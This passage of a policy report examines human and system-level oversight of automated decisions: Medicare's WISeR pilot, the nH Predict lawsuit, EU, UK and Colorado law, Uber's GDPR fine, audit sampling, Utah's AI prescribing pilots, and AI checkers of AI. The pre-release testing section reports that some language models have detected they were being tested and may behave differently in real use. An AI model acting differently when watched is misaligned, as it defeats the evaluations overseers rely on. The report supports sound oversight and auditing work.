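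Opponents have failed to stop WISeR. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines. A month earlier, a Republican-majority House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled. Congress instead passed a stopgap spending law that left WISeR running and expires on 11 December 2026. Democrats will take control of both chambers on 3 January.

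### Responsibility for a wrong refusal

Suppose a clinician at one of these companies confirms a refusal that Medicare's criteria do not support, and the patient goes without treatment. Congress, CMS and the company also contributed to this outcome. Congress allowed CMS to waive some of Medicare's rules for pilots. CMS chose the treatments, the payment method, the deadline and the launch date. The company chose the software and hired the clinician.

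The correspondence makes it easier than usual to tell these contributions apart. CMS can't blame the troubled start in Ohio on ignorance, because Innovaccer had warned it, and it can't claim it had no choice unless something prevented it from waiting. Innovaccer deserves credit for the warning, but that doesn't excuse a portal that still wasn't working after an extra month.

Matthias's responsibility gap explains little of what has gone wrong so far, since unsent letters and late replies are ordinary management failures. The gap could matter if the software misread a patient's records in a way its makers could not have foreseen. CMS and the company would still be accountable for how often such errors happened and how they checked for them.

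The published letters don't make the clinicians a moral crumple zone either, because CMS addressed its complaints to the companies. But the clinicians could still become one under this arrangement. When critics raise the risk of wrongful refusals, CMS points to the clinician's review, and Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* tells doctors that "No request is declined by technology alone." If an audit found hundreds of wrongful refusals, a clinician would have confirmed each one, although clinicians did not set the 25% payment rate or the three-day deadline.

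Whether there is a responsibility vacuum depends on how long the clinicians spend on each file and what they can see. A clinician has both authority and capacity if they read the records and can reject the software's conclusion, but not if they spend 1.2 seconds on each claim, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did. If the patient's doctor provides the treatment despite a refusal and sends a bill, the regional contractor has to deny the claim even if it disagrees with the refusal, so its formal authority is no safeguard.

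CMS remains answerable under every account of what happened, because it chose to run the pilot and can change the terms. This supports critics of the idea of a responsibility gap. But patients and doctors need information before they can demand an answer, and EFF had to sue to get the letters.

The clinician who signs a refusal could have stopped it, but she cannot give herself more time or change how the company earns its money. The company can hire more clinicians, and CMS can extend the deadline or pay for each review whatever the result, as Medicare does with its regional contractors.

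CMS already plans to reduce the clinicians' workload from July 2026, when doctors could become exempt from review if they had made at least ten requests and the company had approved at least 90% of them. CMS could also try Romanchuk and Bondar's second option by requiring each company to name a medical director who answers for the share of its refusals that turn out to be wrong. The director would need control over staffing and the power to pause refusals when clinicians fall behind. Without these powers, she would be in the same position as the clinicians but would have to answer for thousands more refusals.

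## Notice, appeal and the legal right to a human decision

An audit can show how often a system wrongly refuses people, but a person who was wrongly refused needs somebody to reopen her case, and she usually has to appeal to get that.

### What an appeal needs

The worker whose bankrupt employer never paid her can challenge the refusal of her rent support only if she knows about it. She will learn of it by letter if the letter reaches her, but many Robodebt letters went to old addresses. Some decisions come without a letter. For example, an applicant whom hiring software ranks 900th out of 2,400 may never hear from the employer.

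She also needs reasons she can check. If the letter says only that her income is too high, she may assume the agency is right, but if it says her employer reported $2,400 in wages for March, she can see what went wrong. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who studies these rights, gives a similar example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. A rejected job applicant learns little from hearing that an employer considered "employment information", but if she hears that her file shows four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve, she can dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement.

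Then she has to be able to add the missing fact. A form that accepts only payslips would not help this worker, because her payslip shows wages she never received. She needs to be able to send a bank statement or explain the situation to someone by phone.

The person who hears an appeal must be able to change the result. An official who runs the same tax record through the same software will get the same refusal, so she needs the authority to set the record aside. She also needs to act in time, because a tenant who loses her flat after three months gains little from winning her appeal after six. Thornhill proposes protecting people from avoidable harm while a review is pending.

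Under the US Constitution, a government agency generally has to give people notice and a hearing before it takes away an important benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must offer a recipient a hearing before it stops her payments. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American legal scholar Danielle Citron, gave the first full account of how software threatens these protections. Citron described a benefits system in Colorado whose programmers had encoded more than 900 rules incorrectly. They had changed the state's policy without meaning to, and a claimant could not tell from her notice that the rule itself was wrong.

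Citron wanted every system to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted hearing officers to learn about automation bias and explain in writing why they relied on a computer's output. In some cases, she thought, claimants should be able to question an expert about the code. American courts weigh the cost of a procedure against its likely benefit, and an expert may seem too expensive for one small claim. But Citron pointed out that the usual calculation counts only the person at the hearing. If an expert costs $20,000 and finds a faulty rule that affects 5,000 claims, the cost is $4 a claim.

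The saving depends on the agency correcting the other 4,999 claims. Australia's government did not correct other affected claims when tribunals rejected its income averaging. Constitutional due process also binds only the government, so an employee or customer of a private company has to rely on a contract or statute.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In May 2022 Gene Lokken, an elderly man from Wisconsin, went into hospital with a fractured leg and ankle. He had a UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. That summer UnitedHealth stopped covering his care and, despite his appeal, did not pay for the services he received afterwards. Lokken has since died, and his estate is the first of several plaintiffs suing the company in Minnesota.

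The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) blames nH Predict, a program developed by the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients, and predicts how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth told its staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted number of days and disciplined those who did not. They also allege that staff refused to show patients the predictions, calling them proprietary, and that when a patient won an appeal, the company immediately asked for new medical records so that it could start the process again.

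UnitedHealth Group denies all of this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called the program a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and said the company does not use it to decide coverage. Only medical directors make those decisions, according to a company statement in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

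Both sides agree that a Medicare Advantage patient's case can pass through five stages. She presents her claim to the insurer, appeals to an independent review organisation, asks the same organisation to reconsider, and then goes to an administrative law judge and finally the Medicare Appeals Council. This is a long process for someone recovering from a broken leg, who may meanwhile have to leave the nursing home or pay for it herself.

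### Why appeals measure errors badly

The plaintiffs claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base this on an allegation that over 90% of the company's denials are reversed when patients appeal, and they say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, if the company issued 100,000 denials, about 200 patients would appeal and about 180 would win.

If every appeal reaches the right result, 180 denials were wrong and 20 were right. The other 99,800 could be anything. If all of them were right, the error rate among denials is 180 in 100,000, or 0.18%. If all of them were wrong, it is 99,980 in 100,000, or 99.98%. More generally, if a share *a* of people appeal and a share *r* of them win, then

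a·r ≤ share of denials that were wrong ≤ a·r + (1 − a)

The plaintiffs' 90% error rate is correct only if patients who were wrongly denied were as likely to appeal as those who were rightly denied. If 1,000 of the 100,000 denials were wrong, and 18% of those patients appealed compared with 0.02% of the rest, the company would again see about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, but the error rate would be 1%.

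Patients with good cases have more reason to appeal, and their doctors may encourage them, so the reversal rate could be much higher than the true error rate. But the patients most harmed by a wrong denial may be too ill to appeal, or may not know they can. And not every reversal means the original decision was a mistake. A doctor may have sent a missing document with the appeal, or the insurer may have decided that a small claim was not worth fighting. Appeals can also be decided wrongly, as Nick van Terheyden's first appeal to Cigna was.

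Another problem with the 0.2% figure is that it comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace insurance, which mostly covers people too young for Medicare. UnitedHealth disputes both the appeal and reversal figures. Better data exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denied requests for advance approval, and that insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials appealed. With these numbers, the formula gives a share of wrong denials anywhere between 9.3% and 97.8%.

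If those reversals corrected real mistakes, at least one in eleven of Medicare Advantage insurers' denials was wrong. A change in the reversal rate is harder to interpret. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* puts the rate for 2025 at 67%. Insurers may have made better decisions that year, appealed cases may have been weaker, or reviewers may have been stricter. To find out, someone would have to check a random sample of all denials, appealed or not.

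The lawsuit may reveal more about how the decisions were made. A judge dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims in February 2025 but let them argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how it developed and used nH Predict and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program. The company did not have to hand over the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The order does not resolve whether the program decides coverage.

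The case is still far from a verdict. In September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) extended the plaintiffs' deadline for disclosing their experts to 14 October. The court had not yet allowed the case to proceed as a class action. CMS clarified Medicare's guidance in February 2024, telling insurers that they may use software to predict how long a patient will need care but may not end her coverage based on that prediction alone.

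### What European law counts as a human decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers private companies as well as public agencies. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a benefit or an online loan application. Regulators read it as a ban with three exceptions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists these as decisions necessary for a contract with the person, decisions authorised by law, and decisions to which the person has explicitly agreed.

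Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A national law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards. The Netherlands, for example, lets agencies automate decisions the law requires them to make, as long as the decisions do not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A child-benefit payment based on a birth certificate can therefore be legal even if no official is involved.

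The word "solely" could have made Article 22 easy to avoid, because a company could pay someone to approve whatever the software produced. European regulators tried to prevent this in their 2017 guidelines, which require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. The batch signing that former Cigna doctors described would not meet this standard. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority added in a 2025 draft that reviewers must actually overrule the software when warranted.

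In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a decision split between two companies. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, gave the lender her score. SCHUFA told her the score but kept its method secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation from either company, since SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the lender did not know how the score worked.

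A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), concerned the explanation. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that the credit agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in terms she can understand. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could help. An agency that wants to protect a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then decides what the customer may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court followed the ruling that May and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

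In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The new text would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The original article was still in force in October 2026.

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they decide anything. Article 14 requires designers of high-risk AI, including many systems for hiring, credit and public benefits, to make human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most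 systems, the Act does not require a person to review each case, but when software identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 therefore gives the worker with the bankrupt employer no right to have a human decide her claim. Article 86 would let her ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed, in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

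### Uber's €824,990,000 fine

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human-rights group, complained to France's data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), investigated. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for not properly informing drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. Uber is contesting both of those fines.

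In August 2026 the AP fined Uber a further €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings, which cover events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. When it flagged possible fraud, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and to permanent deactivation if they persisted. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The AP found that no human took part in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at the decisions first.

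Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company said suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise a fare, were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. In a statement quoted by Vimal (2026) in *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*, Uber added that it had dropped these policies years ago and that drivers can appeal.

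The figure of 126 covers one year and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total of its own, so outsiders cannot tell how many drivers lost income or for how long. The fine does not depend directly on that number. The GDPR caps fines at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion, and the AP imposed a little under half of that.

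The disagreement over permanent deactivations is about evidence, and a court may have to settle it. An earlier case, decided by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in 2023, suggests what the court will look for. Uber had removed several drivers for alleged fraud, with some involvement from its staff. The court of appeal found that this involvement was not much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the staff knew or what qualified them to judge.

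Uber's point about appeals does not answer the AP's main objection, because the software had already cut off the driver's income and a successful appeal could only shorten the loss. Uber had little reason to act so quickly over a suspicious detour, which might add a few euros to a fare. It could have asked the driver for an explanation while he went on working. Suspending a driver at once is easier to defend if a passenger has accused him of assault, but Article 22 contains no general exception for emergencies. Uber would have to rely on a contract, a law or the driver's consent, or have someone on duty to review the accusation.

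Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. Such appeals often take years. By May 2026, according to PPC Land, courts had annulled or were still considering close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators had announced. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action seeking compensation for drivers.

### Britain and Colorado

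Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its limits on fully automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in British law. Companies and agencies may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, though stricter conditions apply if the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

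Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. When judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. Article 22D lets a government minister specify what does or does not count as meaningful, so the definition could change without a new act of Parliament.

The EU prohibits automated decisions about a driver's account unless an exception applies, while Britain usually allows them if the driver can get them reviewed afterwards. The British approach works well for people who know their rights, but a Dutch survey described by PPC Land found that nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention.

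Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in 2026, before its main duties took effect. The new law, which applies from 1 January 2027, covers important decisions that software makes alone or materially influences, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. A person who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request meaningful human review, if this is commercially reasonable.

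A company will find it hard to escape the Colorado law by adding a person at the end of the process. But people may disagree about which reviews are commercially reasonable, and much will depend on the detailed rules. The state's Department of Law issued an interim draft on 6 October 2026. In a comment on the draft, Thornhill asks for records, made at the time of the decision, of what the human decision-maker considered. Without such records, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether someone reviewed the decision carefully or merely signed it.

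| Law | Main rule | What counts as human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Bans significant decisions made solely by software, with three exceptions | Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 for most high-risk uses) | Designers must make high-risk AI possible to oversee | People who understand the system and can disregard, reverse or stop it, usually without checking each case |
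| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Allows most automated decisions, with human intervention on request | "Meaningful" involvement, which a minister can define further |
| Colorado's 2026 law (from January 2027) | Explanation, correction and review after an unfavourable decision that software influenced | Meaningful human review, if commercially reasonable, under rules still in draft in October 2026 |

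### Is a right to a human decision worth having?

One argument for such a right is that people should be able to speak to whoever decides about them. Research on procedural justice, which studies how people judge the fairness of a process, has repeatedly found that people accept an unfavourable outcome more readily if they could give their side. But this does not show that the hearing improved the decision. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, people thought a process was fairer if they could give their opinion, even when the decision had already been made. An agency could therefore make claimants feel better with a hearing that has no chance of helping them.

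In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. Unlike software, a juror could one day be a defendant. This argument, which does not depend on feelings, is strongest for criminal trials and weaker for parking permits. It gives limited support for having a claims doctor decide when that doctor will never meet the patient and may never face a similar refusal.

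The practical argument for a right to a human decision is that a person can find out facts missing from the record, such as whether a worker ever received her wages. This mainly supports letting the worker add facts, which a language model could also ask her for. A human is necessary if the organisation has not authorised the software to act on her answer, or if the case raises a question that the organisation's rules do not settle.

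The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He points out that human decision-makers also have biases and hidden reasons, and may be less accurate than the machine. He suggests that people would often gain more from a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one made by a system that its operator has properly tested and corrected. Studies of human reviewers give his objection some support, since many reviewers make a good system's decisions worse.

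The effect of a legal right to a human decision depends on when the human gets involved. In the invented benefits agency discussed earlier, officials get 10.5% of claims wrong and the software gets 6.3% wrong. If officials decided all 10,000 claims from the start, they would make 1,050 errors instead of the software's 630, and at five minutes a claim the work would take them 833 hours.

Suppose the agency lets the software decide and offers a human review to anyone refused. The software refuses 2,000 people, 300 of them wrongly. Half of those 300 ask for a review, as do a tenth of the other 1,700. The reviewers spend half an hour on each of these 320 cases and talk to the claimant. They correct 80% of the wrongful refusals they see and mistakenly overturn 10% of the correct ones.

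- They correct 120 errors (80% of 150).
- They add 17 errors (10% of 170).
- The total falls from 630 to 527, and the reviews take 160 hours.

Human reviewers can correct wrong refusals even if they are no more accurate than the software on ordinary claims. People who know that a refusal is wrong are more likely to ask for a review, so the claims that reach reviewers include a far higher share of mistakes. Reviewers also hear facts the software never had. This favours a right to human review on request over a human decision in every case.

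The advantage disappears if people who were wrongly refused do not ask for a review. If only 3% of them asked, the reviewers could correct at most nine errors. An agency can raise that share with a clear letter and a phone line that someone answers. But a patient with dementia in a nursing home may not read the letter, and a driver whose account has closed needs money this week. The agency or company should have a person contact people in such situations before a refusal takes effect. If it cannot do that in time, it can keep paying until the review is over, though some of the money will go to people who were not entitled to it. American welfare agencies have had to keep paying benefits in this way since 1970 for recipients who ask for a hearing.

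## Overseeing the whole system instead of each case

A review on request helps only the people who ask for it. An organisation can also test, monitor and limit the whole decision system, which lets it look for mistakes without waiting for complaints. This system-level oversight takes less staff time than case-level review, in which people check individual decisions, because a few hundred well-chosen cases can reveal a fault that affects thousands.

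### Before the system decides anything

The easiest test is to run the system on old claims whose right answers the agency has already established, and count the mistakes. The agency should use claims that the system was not trained on, since a model can do well on its training cases without doing well on new ones. Australia's Department of Human Services made a comparison of this kind in 2014 and found that income averaging nearly always produced a different debt from a manual calculation, but it launched Robodebt anyway.

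Good results on old cases can also mislead. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They explain that tests before release cannot reproduce the variety of real use because they take place under controlled conditions. A language model may also answer the same question differently the next time, and some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in real use. An agency can measure how much the answers vary by running each test claim several times. To check for the other problems, it has to try the system on live claims.

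It can do this safely with a parallel run, which engineers call shadow mode. The system decides live claims, but nobody acts on its decisions, and officials decide the same claims without seeing its answers. If the system and the officials agree on 9,300 of 10,000 claims, staff investigate the other 700 to find out which was right. They also check a random sample of the agreements, because the officials and the system can make the same mistake. A parallel run can test letters and deadlines too. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, one company sent out blank letters, which it would probably have noticed before any patient did if it had used a parallel run.

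A parallel run cannot show how officials will behave once they see the system's recommendation, so testing that requires having them use the system.

### Starting with a few people

In a staged release, the agency lets the system decide a small share of cases and increases the share only if the results are good enough. In the earlier example of a system that decides 20,000 cases a day, a fault caused 10,000 errors before anyone stopped it. If the agency had started with 1% of the cases, the fault would have caused 100 errors.

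The agency should choose the first cases at random. If it starts with volunteers or simple claims, a low error rate is weak evidence of how well the system will work for the people who come later. The agency should also write down in advance the error rate that would stop the expansion, because managers who have announced a launch date will be tempted to accept whatever rate they find. Even a careful staged release can miss harm that appears only after the stage ends, such as an eviction three months after a claim is refused.

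### How many cases to audit

After the release, the agency can estimate the error rate by having people thoroughly check a random sample of decisions. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An agency that finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three:

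highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/*n*, if the sample contains no errors

| Random cases checked, with no errors found | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit rises if the auditors do find errors. If they find three in 300 cases, the estimated error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%.

These figures hardly depend on how many decisions the system makes. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes an insurer that goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 without hiring more reviewers, so the share they check keeps shrinking. If they check 100 a week throughout, they find and correct about 10% of the errors at first and 2% later. But their estimate of the error rate stays almost as precise, because precision depends mainly on the number of cases in the sample.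 A small sample is therefore a good way to learn whether the system works, even though it leaves most individual errors uncorrected.

Random audits work much less well for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the caseload, a sample of 300 contains about three of its members and has a 5% chance of containing none. To get 300 of them from a simple random audit, the agency would have to check about 30,000 cases, which takes 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. Sampling the group separately takes 50 hours, but the agency then has to weight the results when it calculates the overall error rate. If 1% of decisions outside the group and 20% of decisions within it are wrong, the overall rate is (0.99 × 1%) + (0.01 × 20%), or about 1.2%. Separate sampling only works for groups that the agency can identify from its records.

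An audit also goes out of date when the software, the data or the claimants change. Rao and colleagues say the field hasn't settled how often to monitor these systems or how to divide the work between people and automatic checks. Insurance Thought Leadership suggests a regular schedule plus extra checks after events such as a new model version, a jump in complaints or overrides, or expansion to a new region. The extra checks are sensible because an agency that audits only in January could miss a fault introduced in February for 11 months.

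### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is combining staged release with sampling in a pilot that lets AI prescribe acne treatments. Adults use an app from Nolla Health that chooses from a list of approved treatments based on photographs of their face and their answers to medical questions. It offers only topical treatments and does not cover severe acne.

In a Utah pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before they receive it (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the middle stage has daily reviews and covers 500 patients, which would end it at the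 600th. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

If 100 patients received no wrong prescriptions, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 3%, and 500 such patients would put it below 0.6%. That is reasonable evidence about common mistakes but weak evidence about rare ones. If one patient in 1,000 has a serious reaction, there is a 10% chance of seeing at least one in the first 100 patients and a 39% chance in the first 500. Utah limited this risk mainly through its choice of treatments. Most people can stop using a cream that irritates their skin, so a physician who finds a mistake the next day can usually prevent much of the harm.

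Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, physicians would disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions, and somebody would have to work out who was right. Agreement can also hide missing information, because a physician who sees only the photographs and the patient's answers that the AI saw will not discover something the patient left out.

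An earlier Utah pilot, which began in January 2026, lets Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a physician checks the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to the pharmacy. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the next 1,000 after the renewals are sent. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes the threshold as 250 renewals in each class of drugs, followed by a random check of about 10%. Counting by drug class is better because blood-pressure pills could fill most of a sample of 250 patients overall, leaving a less common drug almost untested.

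Doctronic must report every month how often physicians agreed with the AI, separately for renewals it approved and renewals it refused. Either the company or the state can end their agreement at any time. But people disagree about who should judge the evidence. Utah's medical licensing board challenged the renewal pilot, arguing that the board was best placed to decide whether a renewal met the standard of care. The state's AI office had approved the pilot, so it was reviewing its own decision. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the office declined to suspend the pilot and found that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care".

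The newer pilots reduce this problem somewhat. Utah has brought in outside evaluators, according to the headline of Stevens (2026), *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers the acne pilot, lets state-vetted auditors see patient data with the names removed. It also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm its AI causes.

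In November the AI office published a draft law that would regulate such systems permanently. Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician has assessed the AI's decision for that particular patient before the patient receives it (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). By that definition, only the acne pilot's first 100 patients get a meaningful review. The later checks mostly protect future patients.

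### Testing the reviewers

An organisation can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by slipping cases with a known mistake into their work and counting how many they catch. An audit of the system does not show this. Airports run this kind of test by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, and they tell the screener straight away whether she spotted one.

Suppose an agency plants 50 wrong decisions among a reviewer's files, and she catches 20 of them, or 40%. She also catches 30 real errors. If real errors are about as hard to find as planted ones, the files contained roughly 30 ÷ 0.4 = 75 real errors, and she missed about 45. The agency should also check how often she overturns decisions it knows to be correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 planted errors.

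Planted errors also expose reviewers to mistakes more often, which may help them stay alert. But invented errors may be too obvious, making reviewers look better at catching mistakes than they are. Real mistakes from earlier audits are a better source. The agency must remove planted cases before they affect anyone. It should also tell reviewers that it uses them, because a reviewer who discovers one without warning may reasonably feel tricked.

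### Choosing which cases people see

Most organisations cannot afford to have people review everything, so they try to send them the cases where a review will do most good. Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much freedom to give an AI system:

- how much harm a mistake would do
- whether someone could undo it
- how urgent the decision is
- how easily someone can check the result
- whether an opponent may be trying to fool the system

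By these criteria, software can approve a small payment alone, while a refusal that could cost someone her home should go to a person.

An organisation can also route cases by how likely they are to be wrong. Chohlas-Wood simulated this for SNAP, the American food-benefits programme. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. Experienced staff can reduce errors by checking cases before the benefits go out. A risk model can rank the households for them to check, and a language model can flag specific discrepancies in the files.

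Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking an AI flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a file without a flag takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the threshold, 19 fell below it with flags alone, 25 with risk scores alone, and 26 with both. Where risk scores alone and the combination both succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time. Much of this advantage follows from the assumptions about time and success, although the combination still took less staff time in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied them.

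Routing only uncertain cases to a person misses wrong decisions that look ordinary. Routed cases are also a poor guide to the overall error rate, because they are not typical. SNAP avoids this problem by using a separate random sample for its official audits. An agency that can check 500 cases a month might check the 400 riskiest and 100 chosen at random, and use the random ones to find out what its routing misses.

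### AI that checks AI

A second AI system could check every decision, a job that would take people far too long. There is good evidence that AI can find mistakes in large amounts of material. Ghanem describes a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which the organisers planted 63 security flaws in real software. Without human help, the finalists' systems found 54 of them and 18 real flaws that nobody had known about, at a cost of about $152 per task.

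A checker is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Models that learned from similar data tend to make correlated errors, and Ghanem argues that this is a particular problem for checking. A model is probably bad at recognizing the mistakes it often makes, so a checker built on the same model is unlikely to flag them. Hiring a different company to do the checking may not help, because both companies may have licensed the same model.

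People have this weakness too. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict.

Ghanem suggests measuring the overlap by comparing how often a checker misses the system's own errors with how often it misses errors that somebody else planted. Suppose a benefits system gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, and the checker misses 10% of planted errors. A manager would expect the checker to miss 50 of the 500. But if it misses 40% of the system's own errors, it misses 200. The ratio of the two miss rates is then 4, and it would be 1 for an independent checker. To calculate this ratio, people have to establish the right answer in a sample of real cases, so an AI checker does not remove the need for human audits.

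A different kind of check helps more than a second similar model. A simple program that recalculates the benefit from the payslip will catch arithmetic mistakes even when the language model misses them. But neither the program nor the model can detect that the payslip shows wages the employer never paid. Ghanem would leave people to decide what the system is supposed to do, answer for it, and stop it if necessary.

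### Limits and automatic halts

An audit can take weeks, and a fast system can do a lot of damage in that time. Stock markets limit such damage by halting trading automatically. In the United States, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The first two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. The 7% rule stopped the market on four days in March 2020.

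Another rule covers individual shares. For most large companies, exchanges block trades priced more than 5% above or below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

These circuit breakers react to prices that have already moved, while pre-trade controls check each order before it reaches the exchange. Under the Market Access Rule, which the American stock-market regulator adopted in 2010, a broker's software must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight Capital's software did not reject orders that exceeded the firm's limits.

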